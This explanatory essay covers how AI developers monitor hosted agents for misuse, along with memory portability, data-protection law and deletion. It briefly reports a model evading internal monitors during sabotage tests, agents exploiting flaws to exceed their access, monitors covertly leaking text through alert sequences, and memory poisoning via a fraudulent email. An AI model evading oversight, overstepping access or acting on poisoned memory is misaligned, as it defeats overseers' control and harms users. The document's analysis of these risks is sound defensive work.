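Suppose the accountancy firm's agent asks a hosted model whether to pay an invoice from Calder Fixings, and the request includes the supplier's bank details. In every design, the request reaches the host's servers, where a classifier screens it and the model answers. The contract determines what happens to the text afterwards.

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic or the cloud company stores the text, and automated systems compare it with the firm's other requests. If the systems flag it, an approved reviewer at Anthropic may read the invoice and decide whether to act. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and get a log of who accessed their data.

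Under ordinary zero retention, the provider deletes the text. A classifier may already have labelled the request, but no system can later compare its wording with that of the next forty requests.

With Private Safety Processing, a zero-retention customer keeps the text on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems read it there together with related requests. If they find a pattern of misuse, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to restrict the account. To appeal, the customer can show OpenAI the relevant text. OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

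Enterprise Frontier Safeguards stores the text in the firm's own cloud storage under the firm's own keys. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. An automated monitor reads the stored text and produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The firm's security team collects the case from the firm's storage or through an API, then has to find the matching requests in the firm's own records. For customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitor and the data never leaves that company's environment. The firm must turn on customer-owned storage, its own keys and fully automated review separately.

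The table shows who has each of the six powers over the stored text.

| Power | 30-day rule | Ordinary zero retention | Private Safety Processing, text with customer | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Anthropic or the cloud company | Nobody at the provider | Customer | Customer |
| Read | Automated systems; approved reviewers after a flag | Automated systems, only while processing the request | Customer; OpenAI's automated systems | Customer; automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud company |
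| Change | Not the customer | No stored text | Customer, probably | Customer, probably |
| Copy out | Not the customer, who relies on its own records | No stored text | Customer | Customer |
| Delete | Automatic after 30 days, with exceptions | Automatic after processing, with exceptions | Customer, probably | Customer, under its own retention policy |
| Admit or exclude others | The provider chooses the reviewers; the customer can only give up the model | No stored text | Customer, but it has to admit the automated systems | Customer, but it has to admit the automated systems |

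"Probably" appears because whoever administers a storage account can normally edit and delete its files, whatever the contract requires. In all four designs, the firm also has all six powers over any copy its own harness saves.

None of the six powers covers acting on an alert. In August, before Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS that, in his view, Anthropic wanted enough of the text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Anthropic's new system goes further than OpenAI's approach by giving the customer both the case and the alert. The announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy of the alert.

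Anthropic would still have some information, because it keeps its classifiers' results on single requests even under zero retention. Its usage policy and enforcement systems also apply to customers on the interim arrangement. But it defended the 30-day rule by arguing that single requests aren't enough. If only the customer learns what the monitor found across many requests, Anthropic can't act on those findings, which are the reason it wanted to retain the text.

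### If the customer ignores the alert, deletes the text or is the culprit

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works best against a thief with a stolen key, because the monitor checks for signs of stolen credentials and the firm wants the thief caught. Its main weakness is that a thief who has also broken into the firm's cloud account might read the alerts or delete the evidence. Keeping the logs in a separate account or blocking their deletion for a fixed period would help. Private Safety Processing is better if the theft happens over a weekend, because OpenAI also receives a signal and could suspend the key before the firm's staff return to work.

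If the firm itself is the wrongdoer, it can ignore an alert that only it receives. OpenAI's signal helps, but OpenAI would have to decide whether to suspend a customer knowing only a category and a severity level. An innocent firm could clear itself by sharing the text, but a guilty one could refuse or share a misleading selection.

This weakness may matter less than it seems, because the firms that get these terms are mostly large and easy to identify. A criminal group is more likely to open ordinary accounts or steal a key than to apply for the terms a bank gets. At a bank, the culprit is more likely to be one employee than the bank itself, and the security team, once alerted, will usually catch that person unless he works on the team.

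Both developers can also take back the privilege. OpenAI can move a customer it suspects of misuse to Safety Retention, and Anthropic can withdraw interim zero retention in response to misuse. But OpenAI has to give written notice first, which warns a guilty customer. The change would let OpenAI keep and read flagged requests from then on, but not recover earlier ones the customer had deleted.

According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's monitor can also identify agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. A single firm is unlikely to discover a fault in the model itself, though. Suppose such a fault makes one agent in 500 break a spending limit in a given month. A firm with 20 agents has about a 4% chance of seeing this even once:

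```
1 − (499/500)^20 = 0.039
```

A developer receiving signals from 10,000 agents would expect 20 cases and could see that the model was at fault. The developer would need only a count of alerts by category, not anyone's prompts, which is a good argument for sending it at least as much information as OpenAI receives.

A developer can detect some misbehaviour without storing past traffic. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tool calls, and that this takes significant computing power. Such monitoring should catch an agent that does something plainly wrong in one session. But it is not a complete substitute for stored logs, since Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, according to the same document.

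A firm can also ignore its alerts. Large security teams receive more alerts than they can investigate, so a Safety Case may go unread. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can act even if the firm does nothing. Anthropic could get a similar result with a deadline. If nobody at the firm opened a severe case within, say, three days, the system would send Anthropic the case's category, and the text would stay with the firm.

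Deletion is harder to deal with. The Stack reports that customers keep the data under their own retention policies, so a firm might delete it every night to save money or limit what a thief could take. The monitor could then compare only requests from a single day, unless it retained some information between days, and a slow campaign would look as harmless as it does under ordinary zero retention.

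A developer could detect deletion with the kind of fingerprint that the bookkeeper emails to Mr Harlow. It would compute a fingerprint of each request combined with a random number, send the text and the random number to the customer's store, and keep only the fingerprint. The monitor could later recompute the fingerprints from the stored text. If a request had been deleted, the developer would have a fingerprint with no matching text, and if one had been edited, its fingerprint would be different. The same check would show whether a firm appealing a suspension had handed over genuine text. Neither company's announcement includes such a check, but it would let the developer require customers to keep the store intact if they want continued access to the model, without reading any of the stored text.

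### How an outsider could check that only machines read the text

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise that their staff can't read the text in these systems. The Next Web noted in August that nobody outside OpenAI could yet verify its promise. Holding the logs isn't enough to settle the question, because a firm that lets in a developer's program can't see how the program uses the text it reads.

The monitor can't use encrypted text until it obtains a key, so a firm that controls its keys can log each request as some evidence of access. That record might show when the monitor's account used a key, but not whether a person was operating the account or whether the program kept a copy. The firm could end the risk by refusing further requests, but that would also end the monitoring.

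Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, proposes stronger technical guarantees. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, and his talk covers confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it, and remote attestation, which lets someone at a distance check what program is running. A typical arrangement would work like this:

1. An auditor reads the monitor's code, confirms that it can output only alerts, and records a fingerprint of the program.
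2. A special processor loads the program into protected memory that the computer's administrators can't read. It computes a fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The customer's key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. It releases the key to the text only if both are correct.

If a developer replaced the monitor with a program that also sent text to an employee, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not release the key. The customer wouldn't need to trust the developer's staff on that point, but would still need to trust the auditor and the maker of the processor.

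Software updates complicate this. Each update changes the fingerprint, so somebody has to review the new version before the customer accepts it. A monitor needs frequent updates because attackers keep changing their methods, and a month-long review would leave customers with outdated protection. Tetali lists updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems. During an attack, a developer may badly need a person to read the text, which the system prevents.

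The alerts could themselves leak information. If each alert consists of one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, there are 64 possible alerts, so one alert can carry at most six bits, less than a single character usually takes. But a dishonest program could use a series of alerts as a code, and a thousand of them could carry 6,000 bits, enough for about 750 characters. An auditor would therefore have to check how many alerts the program can send as well as what each one contains. The problem is less serious in Safety Cases, where the alerts go to a customer who already has the text.

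A more basic limitation is that the model also has to read the request. Even perfect verification of the monitor doesn't show what happens on the servers that run the model, where a dishonest host could copy the text before it reaches the customer's store. To rule this out, the host would also have to run the model in protected memory and let customers verify that software. Until then, customers have to rely on contracts, audits and the threat of damage to the provider's business if it were caught lying about keeping no copy. Tetali's talk discusses what these techniques make possible, but it isn't evidence that Private Safety Processing already uses them throughout the system.

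A large customer can at least demand answers. Help Net Security describes how eight members of a security group for major US financial institutions worked with Anthropic on what automated review can access and when a person may look. Mr Harlow can't send an auditor to anyone, so he has to rely on the firm, which relies on what the developer and perhaps an auditor have told it.

### Who can use these systems, and who pays

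Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who store the data in their own cloud account pay to store, read, write and transfer it. Reading the data could cost more than storing it. If a firm produced 10 gigabytes of text a day, a monitor that reread the last 30 days every night would read 300 gigabytes each time. A monitor that kept running summaries would read far less, so the firm's bill depends partly on how the developer designs the monitor.

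Customers also have to qualify. Anthropic's application form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that completing it doesn't guarantee access. Interim zero retention is only for eligible customers' internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their own business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. OpenAI also has to approve customers for zero retention. An approved customer is responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies, and has to set up its own storage if it adds Private Safety Processing.

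Consumers get neither system. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

The bookkeeper can use Fable 5.2 if she accepts 30 days' retention. She could apply for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but it suits a firm with a cloud account, someone to manage encryption keys and a team to read the alerts. More realistically, she could buy accounting software from a company that has qualified and extends the same terms to its customers. Anthropic would then not keep her clients' mail, but the software company might, and it may be a smaller company with weaker security.

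In a simpler version for small owners, the developer could send the bookkeeper a plain-language alert, store only the category, and explain the reason before suspending her account. She would still need storage that the monitor could reach when her laptop was off. A harder problem is that criminals can easily pose as small businesses, which gives the developer a reason to be less generous to her than to a bank.

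### Leaving hosted models

Some firms would rather not depend on a developer's promises. Forlini describes growing interest in "sovereign AI", a term companies have borrowed from governments. For companies, it means controlling their own AI systems, from the chips to the models. A firm might download an open-weight model and run it in its own cloud environment. Developers' new safeguards don't fully address these firms' concerns, because some security experts worry that an AI company could learn from how customers use its models without training on their text.

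The move has drawbacks. Running a model takes more technical skill, and the best open models may be weaker at tasks such as coding or financial analysis. Rob Gregory, the head of information security at the advisory firm Optiv, told Forlini, "You're trading control for responsibility, right?" That responsibility includes watching for misuse, which the model's developer can no longer do.

This gives developers a reason to accept a weaker check if the alternative is losing the customer. Suppose the 30-day rule catches 80% of misuse in the traffic it covers, but a quarter of the traffic moves to models that nobody monitors. The rule then catches 60% of the total. A system that catches 70% and keeps every customer catches more. These figures are invented, and they assume that misuse is as common at the firms that leave as at the firms that stay. Banks and hospitals probably have less deliberate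 misuse, so losing them would reduce the developer's revenue more than its detection of misuse. The comparison also changes for stolen keys, because a firm that has left no longer has a key to the developer's model that someone could steal.

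## Moving an agent's memory and history to another service

An owner who dislikes a developer's terms can switch to another developer, but she may have to leave behind much of what her agent has learned. How much she loses depends on portability, the ability to take records out of one service in a form that another can use. People use the word for at least four different things:

- a download, which gives the user a copy of her records;
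- an import, which puts such a copy into another service;
- a direct transfer, in which one service sends the records to another and the user never handles a file;
- a store that the owner keeps and several agents read, so that changing agents moves nothing.

A company can offer a download that no other service accepts, so a promise of "portability" may be worth very little.

### What would survive the bookkeeper's move

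The bookkeeper already stores her agent's data herself, so her notes on clients, her preferences and her action log stay on her disk when she switches services. Many harnesses can call another company's model once the owner changes a setting and enters a new key. She can no longer use anything the old developer encrypted, such as the model's reasoning and some summaries of long sessions, and she never had the safety record.

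Some of what she keeps may work differently with the new model. It will receive the same instruction to ask before paying more than £500, but it may follow it more or less reliably than the old model did. Her written procedure for checking a new supplier may also work differently, since she may have worded it to prevent a particular model's mistakes. She would be wise to try both on a few small invoices.

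A blog post, *What should survive when you change AI tools* (2026), describes a useful test called a "cold handoff". The user closes one tool and opens a fresh session in another, which has the project's records but not the conversation. The new session should be able to recover past decisions and the next step. The post lists what should survive the change: project state, reusable methods, rules about authority, coordination and evidence. Suppose the agent asked the bookkeeper on Thursday whether to pay a £740 invoice and she replied, "Yes, but not before Monday." If her reply is only in Thursday's conversation, the new agent won't know that she approved the payment or that it has to wait until Monday.

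She would be worse off if she had done the same work in a subscription app connected to her mail and bank.

| What she wants to keep | Download from the app | Import into another app | Her own store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about clients | Scattered through the conversations | Probably, in different words | Yes |
| Preferences | Scattered through the conversations | Probably, in different words | Yes |
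| Procedures | Only as far as she typed them out | Sometimes, as separate files | Yes, but she should retest them |
| Permissions | Only what she wrote about them | The wording at most; she has to reconnect her mail and bank | Yes, in the harness's settings |
| Action log | Possibly, mixed in with the conversations | Unlikely in a form the new agent can use | Yes |

Losing the action log could cost her money. If she switched apps an hour after the old agent paid Northgate Timber £412.50, the new agent might find the invoice in her mail, see no record of a payment and pay it again. To prevent this, she would have to give it a list of paid invoices or make it check the bank first.

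A direct transfer would save her some of this work, but few services offer one. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which promotes such transfers, wrote in *A turning point for AI portability* (March 2026) that they remain a work in progress, although European law has required them for years and the technical obstacles seem small. People who switch between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini move the file or paste the text themselves.

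### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini allow

In late 2026 the three services offered the following:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download conversations | Yes, within seven days | Yes, on the web or desktop | Yes, through Google's Takeout tool |
| Import memory | By uploading a file and asking ChatGPT to save its contents | By pasting text | By pasting text |
| Import conversations | Only as a reference file | No | Yes, as ZIP files |
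| Limits for organisations | No self-service export from Business, Enterprise or Healthcare workspaces | Only the primary owner can export from Team and Enterprise accounts | No imports into work or school accounts |

The download link for a ChatGPT export expires 24 hours after it arrives, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. The ZIP file contains the conversations in JSON, a format that programs read easily, and a page for browsing them. Claude's export has an extra step. In *換AI不用重教一次！*, a tested guide for a Taiwanese business magazine, 蘇 (2026) found that the file users first download is only an index with links to the data. The links work like a one-time key, so 蘇 advises against forwarding them or pasting them into a chatbot.

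Uploading exported conversations to another service often achieves little. OpenAI says that an exported conversation uploaded to ChatGPT will be available for reference in the conversation where the user uploads it, so this doesn't rebuild their history. Gemini lets users import up to five ZIP files a day, each up to 5 GB, and continue their old chats, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks, also move fairly well. ChatGPT's desktop app can import them from Claude, and Claude accepts them as ZIP files.

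Google announced its import tools in March, in *Make the switch* (2026), and was still promoting them in November, in *ICYMI* (2026). As of April, people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK couldn't use them. The bookkeeper lives where the law gives people a right to move their data, but she would have had to do without the best import tool.

When a firm controls the account, an employee like Priya has to ask the firm for her history, and it may refuse. OpenAI advises people to download their data before merging a personal workspace into a managed one, because they may not be able to open an earlier export link afterwards.

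### Asking an assistant to write out what it knows

To import memory, Claude and Gemini give the user a prompt to paste into her old assistant. The old assistant writes out what it remembers, and she copies the answer into the new service. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* includes a prompt to make the old assistant list every stored memory and anything learned from past conversations, without summarising or omitting anything. The list should include dates if available and use the user's own words where possible, and the assistant should confirm at the end whether it is complete.

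The method doesn't need the old developer's cooperation, but the user receives text that a model has generated, which may differ from the stored memory in ways she can't see. A model can write out only what its harness has loaded for that answer. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and that it selects what is relevant to each response. There may therefore be no complete list for it to copy. OpenAI also warns that the memory summary in ChatGPT's settings can leave things out.

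In Jarin and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT's reply to a general question contained only 26 of the 59 details that specific questions brought out. An export like that reply would contain 44% of what ChatGPT could use. Anthropic's prompt is more insistent than the auditors' question and may retrieve more. But its request for confirmation adds little, because the same model answers from the same information.

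More details may be lost when Claude imports the memory. Claude extracts what it treats as key information from the pasted text and stores it as separate entries. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work. If Claude kept four-fifths of the 26 details, about 21 would remain, or 35% of the original 59. That might not matter to a bookkeeper, but someone who had used ChatGPT to track an illness could lose the most important details.

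In 蘇's method for moving from Claude to ChatGPT, the user downloads her conversations, uploads them to Claude and asks for a file that separates her background, instructions, preferences, current projects and any contradictory or outdated information. The prompt tells Claude to list something as a decision only if the user clearly agreed to it. Otherwise an old suggestion from Claude, such as raising the bookkeeper's limit to £1,000, might reach ChatGPT as her instruction. The user then has ChatGPT list what it saved so she can check it. Two models still rewrite the information, but she can compare the result with the original conversations.

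### What the GDPR lets a person take

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and to send it to another company. They can also ask the company to transfer it directly where this is technically feasible. In 2017 guidance, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include data that a company collects by observing someone's use of a service, such as a search history, but not what the company infers from that data.

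Article 15, the right of access, goes further by letting people get a copy of all the personal data a company holds about them, including inferences, though not necessarily in a form that another service can import.

Suppose the bookkeeper has a personal subscription to an assistant, separate from her work. The three records here are made up.

| Record about her | How the company got it | Portable under Article 20? | Accessible under Article 15? |
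|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep my emails short." | She typed it | Yes | Yes |
| "12 Nov 2026, 08:05: asked about tax deadlines" | It recorded her use of the service | Yes | Yes |
| "Gets anxious before tax deadlines" | The assistant inferred it | No | Yes |

An agent's memories are harder to classify, because the assistant may have turned a user's request into a note such as "User prefers concise correspondence". The user's message is portable under Article 20, but the company could argue that the note is derived from it and therefore isn't. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) concludes that an AI system's own outputs often fall outside the right to portability, and that the law rarely forces a company to provide an export button. Article 20 is therefore more useful for moving conversation history than for moving agent memory.

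Article 15 partly makes up for this, because a language model can read almost any text. A printed list of inferences would have been little use to a rival service in 2018, but the bookkeeper could give one to a new assistant today. The company has a month to respond, or three if the request is complex, and it can withhold material to protect other people's rights.

Neither article helps her much with the agent she runs for work, because she is mostly the controller there and has to answer her clients' requests herself. If Mr Harlow changed bookkeepers, he could ask her for a portable copy of the payment instructions he had given her. He could also see the note about his cash flow, but couldn't insist on a portable copy. Article 20 covers only data that a company processes by automated means with the person's consent or under a contract with them. A developer that keeps safety records on other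 legal grounds, such as a legitimate interest in preventing misuse, doesn't have to make them portable.

Her export would also contain other people's information. Under the 2017 guidance, a company that receives the export may not use that information for its own purposes. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models. That would be hard to reconcile with the guidance if the chats were full of Mr Harlow's emails.

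### The EU's rules on switching cloud services

The EU's Data Act may be more useful to business customers because its rules on switching providers aren't limited to personal data. Since 12 September 2025, these rules have applied to "data processing services", a broad term for cloud computing that includes software used over the internet. A hosted agent probably qualifies, although legislators wrote the definition with ordinary cloud services in mind.

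The provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch. If that is technically unfeasible, it must explain why and can take up to seven months. Afterwards the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve her data. The provider may charge no more than its costs for the switch, and nothing from 12 January 2027.

The customer can take all her "exportable data". The Act defines this as the input and output data, including metadata, that she generates directly or indirectly by using the service, alone or together with the provider. It excludes material protected by the provider's or a third party's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. On a natural reading, exportable data includes a hosted agent's conversations and action log. Because the customer's use also generates inferred memories, it may include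 those too, although Article 20 of the GDPR does not cover them. A developer would probably claim trade secrecy for encrypted reasoning and for the workings of its misuse classifiers.

Under the Act, only providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, have to help customers achieve comparable results after a move, so there is no guarantee that the new agent will work like the old one. Software providers have to offer open interfaces and, where no agreed standard exists, export the data in a common machine-readable format. A provider could meet the export requirement by supplying an agent's memory as a well-organised file that no other harness can interpret.

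In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the Data Act's switching rules for custom-made services and for smaller providers under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. The proposal, which was separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026, would make little difference to a customer of a large developer's standard service. The bookkeeper can't rely on the Data Act in any case, because it protects customers in the EU and she works in Britain.

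### A portability law written for social media

The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) goes further than the GDPR by requiring social media companies to provide an interface through which users can share their data with other services continuously. The interface must use an open protocol, a public technical standard without licence fees or patent restrictions. The Act's main duties took effect on 1 July 2026. Users can also ask for a copy of their data, and from July 2027 the company must supply it within five business days. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation.

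Very little of this would apply to an agent. The Act covers websites and apps where account holders create most of the content, have profiles that others can see, and interact with one another. An assistant writes much of the content itself, and the bookkeeper's agent has no followers. Even if legislators extended the definition to agents, the company wouldn't have to hand over "inferences, analyses, or derived data" through the interface. On social media, that exception mostly protects ranking systems and advertising profiles, but for an agent it would cover much of the memory.

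The Act's idea of a social graph, the data on a person's connections and interactions, would be more useful to borrow. From July 2027, companies must get a user's consent before sharing that user's data as part of someone else's social graph. A similar rule for agents would give Mr Harlow a say when his bookkeeper moved her records to a new service. But she would have to ask every client and perhaps every supplier, and one refusal could leave a gap in the accounts. A more practical version might let her move what she needs for the job but not guesses about people's moods and finances.

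The People First Chatbot Act, a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, would require chatbot companies that retain chat logs to keep them in a portable format that people and machines can read. This would make Americans' right to their conversations clearer, but an owner needs to move more than transcripts.

### One store that several agents can read

*The Memory Walled Garden* (Social Science Research Council, 2025) criticizes downloads because they are out of date as soon as the user has another conversation. It argues that developers should let other applications read an assistant's memory with the user's permission. It surveyed five memory tools that assistants could connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI applications to data and software. None could use the conversations saved in the ChatGPT or Claude apps. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss,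 2025) suggests that each application could keep its own memory and let others query it, or that the user could choose a "hub" that all the applications read and update.

*Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South et al., 2025) proposes the Human Context Protocol as a common way to move a user's preferences between AI services. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* describes a server that connects assistants to whatever software stores the memory. An assistant can use the server's three tools to define how the preferences are organised, search them and update them. A user who changes assistants connects the new one to the same server.

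Suppose she asks a new travel agent to book a train to see a client. It searches her store and finds "aisle seat, nothing before 8 a.m.", but nothing about the client's finances, because she has limited its access to travel. Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a meeting at Stanford, describes the parts such a system needs. One service checks the agent's permission, another selects the least information the task needs, and a log records who read or changed what. The report also recommends keeping what users state separate from what models infer, and letting users see and correct the inferences. That separation would make it much easier to apply Articles 15 and 20 to a memory.

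The bookkeeper can revoke the travel agent's access, but she can't take back what it has already read. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the developer may still have her preferences in its stored traffic for another month. Another limitation is that the protocol deals with preferences, whereas she most needs to move her payment history, permissions and unfinished jobs.

Earlier attempts to give people their own data stores had trouble attracting users. The workshop's participants blame this on how hard the stores were to run and how few applications worked with them. They think language models will help, since people can now state and change their preferences in ordinary sentences. Shah and colleagues have built a prototype, but it can't establish whether the big developers will connect to it. According to the workshop report, those developers have little incentive to do so.

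### Why companies disagree about portability

Lock-in occurs when the difficulty of switching keeps a customer with a service she would otherwise leave. Critics worry that it will get worse as agents' memories improve. Suppose a rival agent would save the bookkeeper £10 a month but take her 15 hours to retrain. If she values her time at £30 an hour, switching costs her £450, which takes 45 months to recover. An import tool that cuts the retraining to three hours shortens that to nine months, which gives her present developer more reason to keep its prices down and its service good.

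Lock-in can also make safety information useless. In *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, Tech and Social Cohesion (2026) questions the value of learning that another chatbot is safer if switching means losing everything the current one has learned. Portability also matters for continuity, because an owner with usable records can have another agent working the same day if a developer suspends an account or withdraws a model.

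Some advocates of portability sell tools for it. Fabric, the company behind onfabric's *Context portability needs unusual partnerships*, builds such tools and argues for a user-owned layer between people and their AI applications. On the sceptical side, *The Private Agent Memory Fallacy* comes from Zep, which sells memory infrastructure to businesses that build agents and may benefit from keeping their users' memories.

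Zep argues that AI companies won't voluntarily give up the data that makes their products better than their rivals'. This is plausible for exports, but the same companies also want to win over their rivals' customers, which is presumably why Google and Anthropic built import tools that work without the previous developer's help.

In Interoperable Context (2026), an open letter, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion take a middle position. They want instructions, skills and documents to work with any agent, but accept that users and platforms may expect conversation histories and memories to stay private within a single agent. Although privacy is a good reason to keep the bookkeeper's history from strangers, it is a poor reason to keep it from a service she has chosen. The distinction also suits companies that want businesses to bring over their working files but would rather not make it easy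 for users to leave.

Zep also doubts that people want the responsibility. Its evidence is that in April 2018, at the height of a scandal over misuse of its users' data, Facebook's US mobile audience was 7% larger than a year earlier. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because people who left Facebook lost touch with friends who stayed, and taking their old posts with them would not have prevented that. Zep is more convincing when it says that few people will keep deciding which agent may see which memory, and for how long. That is a problem for the Human Context Protocol unless its default settings are good, but much less of a problem for a tool that people use once, when they change services.

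Zep also objects that memories lose their meaning outside the application that formed them. If a user wants to "feel healthy", a shopping agent might suggest organic food, while a scheduling agent might book a doctor's appointment. The risk is greatest when very different applications share a memory. Two bookkeeping agents would both be able to follow "pay on the last Friday", but either might be unable to interpret "hold Calder" without the email that explained it.

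Portability might also weaken a developer's incentive to maintain a memory, because the customer can take it to a rival. Chen and colleagues' depletion result doesn't cover a customer who simply changes developers. On the other hand, the customer has more reason to correct a memory she will keep, and in the bookkeeper's case she knows far more than the developer about which entries are wrong.

### Making a transfer safe

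An import can carry an attack from one agent to another. Suppose a fraudster's email has caused the old agent to store a false bank account number for Calder Fixings. When the old agent exports its memory, the false number appears in the same list as the bookkeeper's own instructions, and the new agent cannot tell that it came from an email. Zep warns that one such entry could spread to dozens of agents, and that the companies involved would each blame another for the damage. A record of each entry's source would help, but only if it moved with the entry.

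The exported file is itself a security risk. Lena Slachmuijlder, who works on peacebuilding and wrote the Tech and Social Cohesion article, points out that a readable archive on a phone could endanger its owner at a checkpoint. For the bookkeeper, the more likely problem is a stolen laptop with every client's affairs in one ZIP file. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, has built a free tool called Selective Memory that lets people remove material before they move it. The tool runs on the user's device and uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations in a ChatGPT or Claude export about subjects such as health and money. The user decides what to keep or redact. Using the tool takes some technical skill, and simple keyword rules will miss a secret expressed in unusual words.

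DTI wants services to take more of the responsibility. Its principles, set out in *AI & Data Portability*, call for downloads and direct transfers in documented formats. Each service should vet the other's security and privacy practices before data is transferred. DTI runs a registry of vetted recipients and has developed a common format for conversation exports. It includes the personal data that customises a service, which seems to go further than Article 20, but excludes training data and the model's parameters. DTI doesn't campaign for particular laws, and it works with technology companies, so its principles depend largely on those companies' cooperation.

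The Data Transfer Initiative also acknowledges that portability is harder for agents than for chatbots. A chat history is easy to locate, but the data that customises an agent is richer and may be spread across the harness, the model's host and other services. Since one company often supplies both the model and the harness, regulators could make that company responsible for transferring the data.

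Even with these safeguards, when the bookkeeper moves her subscription, the old service keeps its copy until she deletes it or its retention period ends, so two companies hold her clients' details for a time.

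## Deleting records, and duties to keep them

If the bookkeeper closes a subscription and presses "delete", she will probably assume that her clients' details have gone. But a service can delete a record in one place and keep it in another, so the useful question is where copies remain. From the least complete deletion to the most complete:

- The service hides the record from the user but still stores it.
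- It removes the record from the live store, which the agent searches, but keeps what it derived from the record.
- It also removes the summaries and inferences.
- It also removes or overwrites its backups.
- The developer and any third parties who received the record remove their copies too.

### What a delete button removes

Deleting a chat in ChatGPT doesn't delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat, because OpenAI stores the two separately. According to *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026), "Delete and turn off memory" leaves the chats in place, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete every chat, archived chat and file that contains it, delete it from the memory summary, and disconnect any app that could supply it again. OpenAI may then keep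 logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The rules Rojas quotes set no time limit for a saved memory that nobody deletes, although his headline suggests that the summary lasts 30 days after the user deletes the chat.

Android Authority reports that Gemini users have trouble finding a specific fact they want to delete, and often have to delete whole chats that might contain it. The Columbia Journalism Review counted the phrase "You're in control" five times in OpenAI's documentation about memory. But these services store nearly all memories without the user asking, and users can't be expected to delete something they don't know about.

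In autumn 2026 there were also reports of a personal agent whose "Forget" command only hid messages from the user. The thin evidence for this comes from a December press release by the research institute Mila, *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?* (WebWire), which mentions an investigation but names neither the agent nor the investigators. The release places the investigation in the same week as a leak from another agent, Grok Bot, which *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reported on 7 October. The claim is unconfirmed until somebody identifies the product.

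Engineers often use "forget" for operations that keep the data. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) describes an agent that saves money by "forgetting" long tool results. It replaces each result with a short note and moves the original to an archive, from which it can recover the exact text. In one debugging case, the agent finished with about 232,000 tokens in its prompt instead of 912,000. Similarly, the filter that Goel and colleagues built to stop an agent from using certain memories leaves those memories in storage. Both methods work as their designers intended, but a user who pressed a button marked "Forget" would expect the data to be deleted.

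In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted made-up secrets, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in old conversations and had a memory system summarise the key facts. They then deleted the secrets in several ways and tried to get the agent to reveal them. When they deleted only the original text, they could still recover the secret from the summary in about 20% of cases, no better than if they had deleted nothing. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned text, removing the secret from the summary, and replacing the secret with a marker each reduced this to zero.

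The reported zero is probably too low. The deletion test used only 50 conversations for each setting and counted a secret as recovered only if the agent repeated it exactly. Rewording a random code destroys it, but "Mr Harlow answers slowly when cash is short" can become "chase Harlow by phone near month end" and still reveal his cash-flow problems. A search for the original words wouldn't find the new version.

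### What Article 17 of the GDPR requires

Article 17 gives people a right to have a controller erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies mainly when the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose, when the person has withdrawn the consent the controller relied on, when the person objects and the controller has no overriding reason to continue, or when the processing was unlawful. The controller normally has a month to respond. Under Article 19, it must also tell everyone who received the data from it about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

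The right doesn't apply where the controller needs the data for:

- freedom of expression and information;
- a legal obligation or an official task;
- public health;
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair that work;
- making or defending legal claims.

These exceptions cover only the data needed for their purpose. If tax law requires the bookkeeper to keep an invoice, that requirement doesn't let her keep her agent's guess about the client's mood when he paid it.

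### One request, traced through every copy

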